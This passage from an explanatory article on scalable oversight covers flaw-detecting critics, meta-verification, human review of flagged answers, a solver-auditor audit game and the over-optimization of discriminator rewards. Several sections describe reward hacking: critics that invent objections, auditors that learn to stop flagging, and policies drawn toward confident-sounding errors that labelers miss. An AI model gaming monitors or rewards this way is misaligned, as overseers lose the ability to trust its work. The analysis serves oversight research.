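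Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, found the same problem in newer models. Experts annotated 888 proofs written by models, separating fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. Eleven models judged the proofs and gave their reasons. Another model compared these reasons with the experts' notes, and human experts agreed with its comparisons 96.7% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. The figure fell to 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts', so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. The average drop across models was 12.3 percentage points.

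GPT-5.5 also rejected 21.1% of the valid proofs, almost always because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. A judge this strict presumably also rejects some invalid proofs over harmless details, and is right by accident. At these rates, if half the proofs in a batch are invalid, 78% of GPT-5.5's rejections are correct, but only 58% are correct for the reason the experts gave.

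### Why rewarding correct verdicts does not help

Developers can train a critic by reinforcement learning, which makes the outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The simplest reward is for a correct verdict. Shao and colleagues began this way. Experts scored a set of proofs, and the verifier earned

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's. A second term checked that the output had the right format, with a list of issues and a score.

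Suppose the seventh step of a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero, and an expert has scored the proof 0. One analysis gives a 0 because of the division, and another gives a 0 because of the third step, which is fine. Both earn the full reward, so training reinforces both. More expert-scored data wouldn't fix this, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the flaw an analysis names is real. A critic might even learn to invent objections instead of finding real flaws, if that is easier.

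### Rewarding critiques that lead to better answers

Another approach is to reward a critique for its effects. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for programming with a method they call CTRL. They trained a critic based on the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 18,820 competition problems, in two stages:

1. The model wrote critiques with access to the results of running the program, such as the error message from a failed test. The researchers then trained the critic to write such critiques without seeing those results.
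2. The critic wrote a group of critiques of the same program, and a fixed copy of the original model revised the program once for each. A critique earned 1 if the revised program passed all the tests and 0 if it didn't. Training favored the critiques that did better than the rest of their group.

On CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, the original model solved 7.88% at the first attempt. Revising after its own critique raised the solve rate to only 8.36%. One critique from the trained critic raised it to 11.76%, and five rounds of critique and revision raised it to 16.24%. A single round with the trained critic made a correct program incorrect on 0.85% of the problems, compared with 1.82% when the model critiqued itself. Five rounds with the critic also raised the solve rate of GPT-4o, a stronger programmer, from 20.61% to 25.45%.

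Most of the improvement in detecting flaws came from the first stage of training. The critic's F1 score for judging programs, averaged over passing and failing ones, was 61.2 before training, 68.6 after the first stage and 69.1 after the second. The second stage did make the critiques much more useful for revision.

The reward also doesn't require the named flaw to be real. Bad advice can still lead to a good program, for instance if the critic objects to the wrong function and recommends a rewrite that happens to remove the bug. This may not be rare, since programs changed more after CTRL's critiques than after self-critique (average similarity to the originals was 0.31 versus 0.48). Whether the named flaw is real hardly matters to a programmer who wants working code, but it matters a great deal to an overseer who wants to know what the flag meant.

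Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, examined what goes wrong when the reward depends only on the revised answer. One model, the actor, answered school mathematics problems, a critic judged the answer and commented on it, and the actor revised it. They tried three rewards for the critic:

- 1 if the revised answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.
- The correctness of the revised answer minus that of the original.
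- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

With the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative. It spoiled fewer correct answers but did not get much better at getting wrong ones fixed. With the third, it became too aggressive, getting more wrong answers fixed but spoiling too many correct ones. Each reward made the critic better at judging either correct or incorrect answers and worse at judging the other kind.

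A short calculation suggests why. Let q be the probability that the original answer is wrong, f the chance that an objection gets a wrong answer fixed, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. Under the first reward, objecting pays if

$$q f > (1 - q)\, b$$

The second reward gives the same condition, because the critic can't change whether the original answer was correct. If f and b are equal, the critic should object only when the answer is more likely wrong than right. If right answers are easier to spoil than wrong ones are to fix, it should object even less often. Under the third reward, spoiling a right answer lowers the reward by only 0.2, so the condition becomes qf > 0.2(1 − q)b. With f and b equal, objecting gives a higher expected reward whenever q exceeds one sixth, so a critic that is 80% sure an answer is correct would still do better by objecting.

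Xi and colleagues solved this by training the critic in two stages. The first stage rewards the critic only for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. The second also rewards it for a correct revision and penalizes it for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. They report that Qwen2.5-7B gained 9.02% on the tasks used in training and 5.70% on other tasks.

This two-stage training restores the critic's ability to detect flaws, but the first stage has the weakness that Shao and colleagues identified, because the critic gets the full reward for a correct verdict even if its critique is wrong. The second stage probably removes some invented critiques, because an actor that follows a false objection will often fail to fix the answer. But that stage doesn't check critiques directly, and both stages need problems with known answers.

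### Checking whether the flaw exists

Shao and colleagues therefore added a check on the critique itself, which they call meta-verification. Experts read the verifier's analyses and scored them 0, 0.5 or 1, mainly according to whether the issues they named existed. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these scores. They then retrained the verifier with the reward

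$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where the last term is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. An analysis gets 0 if all the issues it names are unfounded, and 0.5 if only some are. If the issues are all real but don't justify the verifier's score, it also gets 0.5. Applied to a proof with a fatal flaw, which an expert has scored 0, these rules give the following rewards if the meta-verifier makes no mistakes:

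| The verifier's analysis | Reward for the score alone | Reward with the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Names the fatal flaw, scores 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Names a flaw that is not there, scores 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Names only a real but minor slip, scores 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Names only a real but minor slip, scores 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finds nothing, scores 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows why the two terms have to be multiplied. The meta-verifier checks only the flaws that an analysis names and ignores any that the analysis misses. It is instructed to accept an analysis that finds no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. A verifier rewarded on this check alone could get the maximum reward by never reporting a flaw.

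With the second check, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that produced these quality figures also supplied the reward, so they may overstate the improvement. Still, the earlier verifier scored proofs just as accurately while giving worse reasons, so an overseer can't infer from accurate verdicts that the critiques are sound.

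In Kong and colleagues' experiments, checking the reasons seemed to improve the verdicts. A verifier rewarded only for its verdicts rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, while one also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1%, and the two accepted nearly the same number of valid proofs. The test set had only 94 proofs, so a few of them could account for the difference. The check was also stricter than most overseers could apply to a flagged answer, because it compared the verifier's reasons with experts' notes on the same proof and could penalize a missed error. Overseers usually have no such notes.

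Even a critique that passes a good check may not explain why the model flagged the answer. The model may have named a real but minor flaw when something else caused the high score. If the score stays high after the named flaw is fixed, the search for the explanation should continue.

### When the search finds nothing

If a flagged answer has gone through the whole procedure and no critique has held up, the flag may have been a false alarm, the model may be unable or unwilling to name the flaw, or the search may have missed a flaw that the model could have named.

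The numbers in the following calculation are purely illustrative. Before the search, let the flag mean an 80% chance that the answer is flawed, made up of 60% for a flaw the model would name if asked often enough and 20% for one it would not. Assume that the search finds 80% of the nameable flaws and that the human never accepts an invented critique. The search then fails in 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of all cases because it missed a nameable flaw, in 0.2 because the flaw was not nameable, and in 0.2 because the answer was sound. Dividing each by the total, 0.52, gives the probabilities after a failed search:

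| | Before the search | After a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw the model would name | 60% | 23% |
| Flaw the model would not name | 20% | 38% |
| No flaw | 20% | 38% |

The probability of a nameable flaw has dropped by more than half, but the answer still has a 62% chance of being flawed. Even if the search were certain to find any nameable flaw, finding none would only lower that chance to 0.2/0.4 = 50%.

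The chance that a flagged answer is flawed, after the model has searched for a flaw and found none, depends heavily on what share of flaws the model can't or won't name. In mathematics this share should be small, because a flawed proof usually has a step someone can point to. If every flaw were nameable and the search found 99% of them, the same flag followed by a failed search would leave only a 4% chance of a flaw. This makes it more reasonable for Shao and colleagues to give a proof full marks when no issue holds up. In their most intensive tests, they kept refining proofs until one passed all 64 verification attempts or the rounds ran out. The problems that experts judged fully solved had proofs that passed all 64, and for the others the model could typically identify what was wrong. There is less reason to expect such results for a summary or a research proposal.

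Repeating a failed search helps less than one might expect because attempts by the same model tend to miss the same flaws. Kong and colleagues' final verifier missed 23% of invalid proofs in a single pass. When it read each proof eight times and any pass could reject the proof, it still missed 15%. Eight independent passes would have missed fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000. An overseer who multiplies the miss rates of repeated attempts will therefore become far too confident that no nameable flaw remains. Measuring the miss rate of the whole search on answers with known flaws is safer, although even that will be too optimistic if those flaws are easier to name than the ones that arise in practice.

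## Flagging answers for human review

If a model flags an answer but no critique of it holds up, the overseer can still ask a person to review the answer. Reviewers' time is expensive, so the overseer needs to know how many answers the model will flag and how many of those flags will be right.

Take 1,000 answers, 100 of them flawed, and the same hypothetical discriminator as before, which flags 80% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones:

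| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |

Only 47% of the flags are right, because sound answers far outnumber flawed ones and some are flagged by mistake. The flags still save a lot of work, since 170 answers picked at random would include only about 17 flawed ones. Only 2.4% of the unflagged answers are flawed, but these make up a fifth of all flawed answers.

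### Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more flaws through. The right balance depends on what a review costs and what a missed flaw costs. Let p be the probability that an answer with a given score is flawed, c the cost of reviewing it, L the loss if a flaw gets through, and r the chance that the reviewer finds a flaw that is there. A review pays for itself if

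$$p \, r \, L > c, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{c}{rL}$$

Suppose a review costs $20 and a missed flaw costs $500. With a perfect reviewer, the overseer should send an answer for review if it has more than a 4% chance of being flawed. With a reviewer who finds half of the flaws, the cutoff rises to 8%, because each review prevents half as much loss on average. If a missed flaw costs only $50, the cutoff for the second reviewer is 80%.

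The rule applies to the answers right at the threshold, not to the average flag, so a high rate of false alarms does not by itself justify raising the threshold. Even if 53% of flags are false alarms, an overseer should lower the threshold and accept more of them when the answers just below it are flawed 10% of the time and the cutoff that follows from the costs is 8%.

To apply the rule, the overseer needs a probability. A discriminator's score can serve as one only if it is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 90% of the answers that score 0.9 are flawed. An uncalibrated score can still rank answers well, so an overseer with a fixed budget of 100 reviews can review the 100 highest-scoring answers. But the ranking doesn't show whether 100 reviews are too many or too few.

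Calibration also goes out of date when the policy improves. If a score meant a 50% chance of a flaw when 10% of answers were flawed, the same score means only about a 32% chance once the flaw rate falls to 5%.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested whether a calibrated score can show where human review helps. An AI rater searched the web and judged whether single sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers ran the rater 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of usable runs that agreed with it as the confidence score.

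The AI rater judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. The majority vote of several crowdworkers without AI help was correct on 80.6%, so handing every sentence to people would have lowered accuracy. The researchers instead used the human verdicts only for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. Combining the two raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

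The gain is small because people decided only 15% of the sentences and were about 11 percentage points better on them. It may be even smaller on new material, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to report the result.

This scheme accepts the AI's verdict of "inaccurate" when the AI is confident and sends people the cases where it is unsure. An overseer who reviews the answers with the highest flaw scores does nearly the opposite. If the discriminator's confident verdicts have usually been right, reviewers will help least on those answers and may overrule correct flags. The case for reviewing confident flags is stronger if nobody has measured how often they are right, or if rejecting a sound answer would be harmful.

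### Checking the answers nobody flagged

If people review only flagged answers, the overseer never learns about the 20 flawed answers that the discriminator passed. A discriminator that flagged almost nothing could look excellent, because its few flags might all be right. So the overseer also has to review a random sample of unflagged answers.

At a rate of 5%, reviewers read about 42 of the 830 unflagged answers and can expect to find one of the 20 missed flaws. Since each unflagged answer has a 1 in 20 chance of review, each flaw found stands for 20. The resulting estimate of the number of missed flaws is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions, but a single round may be far off:

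| Missed flaws found | Probability | Estimated number missed | Estimated share of flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 20 | 80% |
| 2 | 19% | 40 | 67% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 60 or more | 57% or less |

More than a third of the time, the overseer would conclude that the discriminator misses nothing. The standard deviation of the estimate is 19.5, almost as large as the true number. Reducing it to a quarter of the true number at the same review rate would take more than 600 random reviews from about 15,000 answers, and the policy may change before the overseer has collected that many.

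The estimate also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they find half of the flaws in the answers they review, the estimate will average 10 instead of 20. Collecting more reviews makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove this error.

### The solver and the auditor

Random review also matters while the discriminator is being trained, because training can teach it to stop flagging answers. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a model borrowed from the economics of crime. A solver writes answers, and an auditor decides whether to subject them to a resource-intensive check. Both learn from rewards. An incentive here means only that training makes a behavior more likely, so neither the solver nor the auditor has to reason about its reward.

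In the simplest version, the check is always right. The solver receives r_A if its answer passes the check or nobody audits it, and a lower reward, r_M, if the answer fails. The solver also gains Ω from a bad answer, because ordinary training can reward plausible guesses. The auditor receives r_catch for catching a bad answer and loses r_fp for auditing a good one. Every audit also reduces the auditor's reward by r_audit.

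Let p_align be the share of good answers and p_audit the share of answers audited. Bad answers stop paying off for the solver once the expected penalty equals the gain, p_audit(r_A − r_M) = Ω. The auditor neither gains nor loses by auditing if the expected reward for catches equals the expected costs, (1 − p_align)r_catch = p_align r_fp + r_audit. If both hold, neither side can do better by changing its behavior. Solving for the two shares gives what game theorists call a mixed equilibrium:

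$$p_{\text{align}} = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{audit}} = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}$$

The solver's penalty appears only in the formula for the audit rate. Suppose Ω is 1, the gap between r_A and r_M is 5, and the auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 2 for a false positive and loses 1 for each audit. Then 75% of answers are good, and the auditor checks 20% of all answers. Doubling the gap to 10 halves the audit rate to 10% but leaves the share of good answers at 75%. A heavier penalty at first makes the solver behave better, but audits then catch too little to be worthwhile, so the auditor cuts back until bad answers are worthwhile for the solver again. Doubling the reward for a catch instead raises the share of good answers to 86%.

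Training doesn't generally settle at this equilibrium. When the solver writes bad answers, the auditor gets more reward by auditing, and the solver then does better by writing good answers. Once the answers are good, auditing is a waste, but when the auditor stops, the solver does better with bad answers again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards during training to keep the pair close to the state people want, with good answers and few audits.

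### What the 52% means

In their experiment, two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model served as solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or abstained. The auditor wrote a short test that it predicted the program would fail, or abstained. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favoring those that had led to better results on held-out problems. The controller scored a correct program that the auditor left alone at 1, a caught error at 0.5, an abstention at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and an uncaught error at −1. With these values, flagging a program raises the expected score if the chance of an error exceeds about 46%. This cutoff is much higher than the 8% in the example above because a false alarm on a correct program loses 1.3 points, almost as much as the 1.5 points gained by catching an error.

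The researchers define the hallucination rate as the share of all samples where the solver submits an incorrect program. On held-out problems, it fell from 61.9% to 28.6% under the changing rewards. The best of the three main baselines, which trained the same two models under one fixed set of rewards, ended at 59.8%, and the reported 52% reduction is relative to that figure. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the rate was 56.75%, compared with 84% for a baseline with simple right-or-wrong rewards, a relative reduction of 32%.

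Much of the improvement came from abstaining. When the researchers prevented the trained solver from abstaining, its programs failed on 58% of the held-out problems and 85% of the LiveCodeBench problems, close to the untrained model's error rates (though the two measures are not strictly comparable). The solver had mostly abstained on problems it would have gotten wrong. When it was forced to answer them, its programs failed on 86% of those in the held-out set and 99% of those in LiveCodeBench. But on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems overall than the right-or-wrong baseline, and by the researchers' scoring it did worse than the untrained model. Each result comes from a single training run.

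The baseline that ended at 59.8% is more informative about flags. Partway through training, its auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the fixed rewards, which provided too little incentive to keep inspecting once correct programs became common. This fits their theory, but most of the solver's programs for held-out problems were still wrong at the end, so the auditor may also have abstained because tests that expose errors are hard to write.

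The experiment doesn't test unexplained judgments, because a failing test is close to a critique. Anyone can run it.

### A protocol with random review

In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues describe a protocol that does use bare flags, with a costly judge, such as a human or a debate, for the final verdict. They have not tested it experimentally. For each question:

1. The solver submits an answer or abstains.
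2. The auditor flags the answer or lets it pass.
3. The judge reviews every flagged answer, and each unflagged one with probability ρ. The random draw happens after the answer and flag are fixed, and neither model can see it.

If the judge finds a flaw in an unflagged answer, both models can lose reward, so the auditor can't do well just by flagging nothing. Unjudged answers do not count as correct in either the training data or estimates of quality. To estimate average quality from the judged answers, the overseer gives each flagged answer a weight of 1 and each randomly reviewed one a weight of 1/ρ, which is 20 at a 5% review rate. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, but only for quality as the judge sees it, and they warn that a small ρ makes it very noisy.

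Random review alone doesn't guarantee that the solver learns to write good answers. Let q_M be the chance that the judge sees a bad answer and q_A the chance that the judge sees a good one. Let κ_tp be the chance that the judge rejects a bad answer it sees, and κ_fp the chance that it rejects a good one. Ignoring accidental errors by the solver, the penalty deters bad answers if

$$(r_A - r_M)(q_M \kappa_{\text{tp}} - q_A \kappa_{\text{fp}}) > \Omega$$

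With the discriminator from the beginning of this section and 5% random review, the judge sees 81% of the bad answers and 14.5% of the good ones. If the judge rejects 45% of the bad answers it sees and 5% of the good ones, the gap between the solver's two rewards must be at least 2.8 times the gain from a bad answer to deter bad answers. If the auditor never flags anything, the judge sees 5% of both kinds, and the gap must be at least 50 times the gain. Random review provides some deterrence, but most of it comes from the flags.

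### How people respond to a verdict without reasons

These formulas use a fixed chance that the reviewer finds a flaw, though in practice that chance depends on what the reviewer sees. The two studies by Recchia and colleagues on confirmation bias show that it can be hard to improve on a verdict that is usually right.

In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban. The model answered three of each person's four questions correctly. People were right 55% of the time before they questioned the model and 71% afterwards. Anyone who had accepted all the model's answers would have scored 75%. The researchers also read the 72 conversations where someone got the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the right answer from its replies, or both. A reviewer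 who has only a flag can't do this, because the flag comes with no explanation to question.

In the second study, 106 freelancers saw the model's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Their accuracy was 74%, or 73% with research guidance from the model, compared with 75% for the model itself. Another ten people did the research without seeing the model's answer and also reached 73%. Two of these ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 in the main groups, but ten people are too few for a firm comparison. Participants' confidence in the model's wrong answers grew in both waves of the study, even though those in the second wave could earn $15 for each correct answer.

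These participants had reason to believe the answer they were checking. A flag gives a reviewer reason to expect a flaw, so the same bias could lead the reviewer to find fault with a sound answer. Neither study tested this, but it would matter in the example above, where 90 of the 170 flagged answers are sound. One precaution is to mix the flagged answers with the randomly chosen ones without marking which are which. The reviewer would then see about 212 answers, 38% of them flawed. The reviewer would also read the flagged and randomly chosen answers with the same care, which makes the estimate of missed flaws more trustworthy. But the reviewer wouldn't know which answers to check more closely.

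### Verdicts, confidence scores and evidence

Jain and colleagues came closer to testing a bare flag. They gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI rater's output and compared them with a group that had no assistance. These are the results for the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | More accurate than without help | No clear difference |
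| Verdict and confidence score | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Verdict, reasoning and evidence | More accurate (86%) | Less accurate |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate (79.3%, against 71.3% without help) | No clear difference (64.0%, against 61.5%) |
| Search results alone | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Only the search results with selected quotations clearly improved accuracy overall. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict gained more when the AI was right, but lost that gain when it was wrong. The confidence score didn't prevent this, although it was 62% or lower for all of these sentences. The verdict alone seems a little safer than the verdict with a score, but the two conditions may not really differ, since the verdict alone also lowered accuracy somewhat when the AI was wrong, an effect that narrowly missed statistical significance.

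When the researchers collected more ratings with the quotations and took majority votes, accuracy on the 280 sentences reached 84.5%, raising combined accuracy on all 1,918 sentences to 91.3%. Raters from earlier rounds could take part, so practice may account for some of the gain. By a later round, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The quotations no longer helped raters, and seeing the complete output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate. An overseer who has found a helpful way to present flags should therefore test it again once reviewers have gained experience.

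People may also check a verdict more thoroughly when it comes without an explanation, if checking is easy. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could open two evidence documents with a click. One group got no explanation, and the others got an explanation of either the verdict or the system's uncertainty. Participants could use the verdict or choose to "do more research".

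Among people given no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they relied on the verdict. Overall, participants relied on 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They distinguished correct verdicts from wrong ones better than the confirmation bias studies might suggest, probably because the relevant documents were already on the screen and the researchers had told them to consider the documents reasonably reliable. The freelancers had to find their own sources on specialist subjects.

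*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that people rely on AI answers less appropriately when the answers are complex. The study compares full source texts, retrieved passages and model explanations as aids for checking extracted data.

For factual claims, an overseer should send the reviewer the flag together with the relevant sources, even if the model can't write a critique. It is less clear what to send with a flagged proof or research proposal, because there may be no document that shows, for example, why a proposed experiment won't answer its question.

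### When the reviewer finds nothing

Suppose reviewers never reject a sound answer and find 45% of the flaws in flagged answers, the rate at which the assisted labelers of Saunders and colleagues found planted flaws in summaries. Of the 170 flagged answers in the example, they would reject 36 and pass 134. Of the 134 they pass, 44 (33%) would be flawed, more than three times the rate among all answers. Reviewers would have to find 97% of the flaws for the answers they pass to be as safe as the unflagged ones.

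The reviewer can now overrule the flag and release the answer, hold the answer back, or escalate it to someone with more time or expertise. If a missed flaw costs $500, releasing one of the 134 answers carries an expected loss of about $164, so release makes sense only if having the answer is worth more than that. Holding the answer back makes sense if it can wait or is easy to replace.

Whether to escalate an answer depends on what the next reviewer can add. Suppose a specialist costs $100 and would find half of the flaws that the first reviewer missed. Escalating would save about $82 on average compared with releasing the answer, which is less than the specialist costs. If a missed flaw costs $5,000, the saving is about $820. Half may be optimistic, though, because flaws that survive a first review are likely to be harder to find.

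The record should distinguish "checked and found sound" from "found nothing". If the overseer counts all 134 answers as sound, the discriminator will seem to have been right in 36 of 170 cases, or 21%, when it was right in 47%. The overseer might then raise the threshold or stop using the discriminator, even though it detects flaws that reviewers can't see. The review form in Warren and colleagues' experiment made a similar distinction by letting people who declined to use a verdict say either that the AI was wrong or that they needed more information.

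### What a bare flag can justify

An overseer can justify reviewing or delaying a single answer without knowing what the flaw is, just by weighing the burden of doing so against the harm it might prevent. That isn't enough to justify withdrawing a model or delaying a product, because other people have to agree to the decision and bear its consequences.

In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research argues that people are rarely persuaded by evidence they can't understand. The post is about using evidence from models' internal activity to show that they pursue harmful aims. Its main example is a system trained to report honestly what another model's action would lead to. The system reports that the action would have very bad consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't see how it would,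 even after an explanation. Redwood predicts that this report would not prompt a strong response, even if the theory and experiments behind the method were excellent. To convince enough people, the evidence would have to rest at least partly on behavior they can recognize as bad.

This is a prediction about how people will react, and it doesn't settle how strong the evidence is. An unexplained flaw judgment has the same difficulty because, although it comes from a model's output rather than its internals, it gives a manager no more to examine. It is also usually weaker evidence than the hypothetical report in the post, since more than half of the flags in the example are false alarms.

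Redwood Research allows that such signals have other uses, several of which apply to flags. They can guide a search for evidence that people do understand, such as an input on which the model does something plainly wrong. The search has to be limited, because enough searching could probably make any model look bad. People who already trust the signal can take easy precautions. A signal can also trigger commitments that everyone accepted beforehand, perhaps even in a binding contract.

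For flags, a commitment of this kind could depend on how many answers the discriminator flags instead of on any single one. In the example it flags 17%. If it flags 30% of a new model's answers to the same questions, and still catches 80% of flaws with a 10% false alarm rate, the share of flawed answers is

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} \approx 29\%$$

compared with 10% before. That is a good reason to delay a release, and people can check the calculation although nobody has explained a single flaw. They can't take the two rates for granted, however. The new model might write in a style that triggers more false alarms, so reviewers would first have to measure both rates again on its answers, using some whose ground truth they know.

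## Using flaw judgments as a training reward

Reviewing flagged answers doesn't change the policy, so it goes on making the same mistakes. If the discriminator's score serves as a reward instead, training can make those mistakes rarer. It works in rounds:

1. The policy writes several answers to each question.
2. The discriminator gives each answer a flaw score s between 0 and 1, and the answer earns a reward of 1 − s.
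3. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that earned more than the average for their question, and lowers the probability of the rest.

Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[1 - s(q,a)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

averaged over the questions q. Here π_ref is the starting model and β sets the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the answers that the policy writes. An answer whose probability has risen from 1% to 10%, for example, contributes a penalty of β ln 10, or about 2.3β. For a single question, the policy that maximizes J gives each answer a probability proportional to

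$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a) \, e^{(1 - s(q,a))/\beta}$$

Suppose the question is which of Yafa's relatives the soldiers took, and the policy only ever gives three answers. The discriminator scores the correct answer and the common mistake sensibly, but it gives its lowest flaw score to a rare wrong answer. With invented scores, training would have these results:

| Answer | Flaw score | Before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.025 |
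|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her father (correct) | 0.20 | 39% | 71% | 90% | 9% |
| Her mother | 0.90 | 60% | 27% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Her uncle | 0.05 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 91% |

Training raises the average reward from 0.38 to 0.62, 0.81 and 0.94 with successively weaker penalties. The share of correct answers also rises at first, but then collapses. This is over-optimization: raising a measured score past the point where true quality rises with it. The best of the three penalties is 0.1, but finding that out requires checking the answers.

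### Ordinary reward models

Training on a judgment without a critique is already standard practice. To train a chat model on human preferences, developers ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model outputs a number without giving reasons. Saunders and colleagues note that such a model could have replaced the discriminator in their experiments.

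This is tolerable because people could have judged any of the answers themselves, and the reward model mainly saves them time. If developers suspect that it has stopped tracking quality, they can have people grade 200 answers from the newly trained policy and compare the grades with the rewards. In the example, anyone who read the story would notice the answers about an uncle and stop the training.

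If people can't supply the labels, developers have to train the discriminator on something else, such as verdicts on easier questions, and hope that it generalizes. They can no longer find its mistakes by having people grade a sample of answers, because the graders can't see those mistakes either. They also no longer have a way to choose β, because they can observe only the average reward, which rises whether the answers are getting better or worse.

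### The case for training on the score

The case for doing it anyway starts from the discrimination–critique gap. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The discriminator detects flaws that critiques miss.
2. The labels it learned from are not systematically misled.
3. It stays accurate on the answers that training will produce.
4. Therefore, training on its score yields better answers than training on critiques.

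The alternative is to train on critiques. A critic objects to each answer, a person judges the objection, and the policy earns a reward if the objection fails. A flaw that the critic can't name therefore doesn't reduce the policy's reward. Saunders and colleagues warn in an appendix that a model may be able to write good answers and yet be unable to explain why its worse ones are worse. In that case, training on critiques doesn't reward the good answers more than the worse ones, and the model learns to write answers that merely look good.

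There is good evidence that the discriminator detects more flaws than the critic in the 2022 summaries. This is less clear elsewhere, since the critic did better on several of the artificial tasks. Selecting answers by their critiques also consistently improved on not selecting, except on tasks that the models couldn't do at all.

### Careless labelers and misled labelers

Discriminators usually learn from human verdicts, and people miss flaws. If they miss them through carelessness, their errors are noise, which averages out with enough labels. If they are systematically misled, more labels only teach the discriminator the same mistake more reliably. Saunders and colleagues draw this distinction and think their own labels may have suffered mainly from carelessness.

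Suppose labelers object to 10% of sound answers and 45% of flawed ones. If every flaw is equally easy to miss, a well-trained discriminator scores sound answers 0.10 and flawed ones 0.45. The reward is one minus the score, so sound answers get 0.90 and flawed ones 0.55, and training favors sound answers. Now suppose half of the flawed answers contain a clumsy error, which labelers catch 85% of the time, and half contain a confident-sounding error, which they catch 5% of the time. Labelers still object to 45% of flawed answers overall, but answers with a confident-sounding error get a reward of 0.95, more than sound answers, so training will steer the policy toward them.

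The appendix warns that a discriminator that learned from flawed labels might favor misleading answers, even ones that would not easily have fooled the model itself. Selecting answers with that discriminator would then produce a misleading policy.

The undiscovered security vulnerability is an extreme case. Vulnerable code earns the same reward as secure code, so if the vulnerable version is shorter or easier to write, the reward doesn't discourage it. A critic has a better chance of catching the vulnerability, but Saunders and colleagues add that it may be unable to explain some vulnerabilities. They say correct labels would be better still, though these may be impossible to get.

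Which reward is better therefore depends on the kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Discriminator trained on human verdicts | Critiques that a human checks |
|---|---|---|
| People notice it unaided | Penalized | Penalized |
| People recognize it only when someone points it out | Not penalized, unless the discriminator generalizes beyond its labels | Penalized if the critic names it |
| Labels reflect it, but no critique states it | Penalized | Not penalized |
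| People can't recognize it even with an explanation | Not penalized, unless the discriminator generalizes beyond its labels | Not penalized |

Relying on the discriminator for flaws that people can't recognize at all depends on how it generalizes. It would have to report what the model has worked out (a "direct translator"), but its training data would fit a discriminator that predicts what people would judge (a "human simulator") at least as well.

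One way to investigate this is to use a task that experts can grade and non-experts cannot. Ajeya Cotra proposed this setup in 2021, and Saunders and colleagues take it up. Developers can create the gap by hiring people without the relevant training or by giving them too little time. In Saunders and colleagues' version, the discriminator learns from the experts, while the non-experts judge answers with a critic's help. This measures how much the critiques leave out, but it gives the discriminator good labels by design. To imitate a task that nobody can check, developers would have to train the discriminator on the non-experts' verdicts and keep the experts for grading the final policies.

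### Accuracy on the answers that training produces

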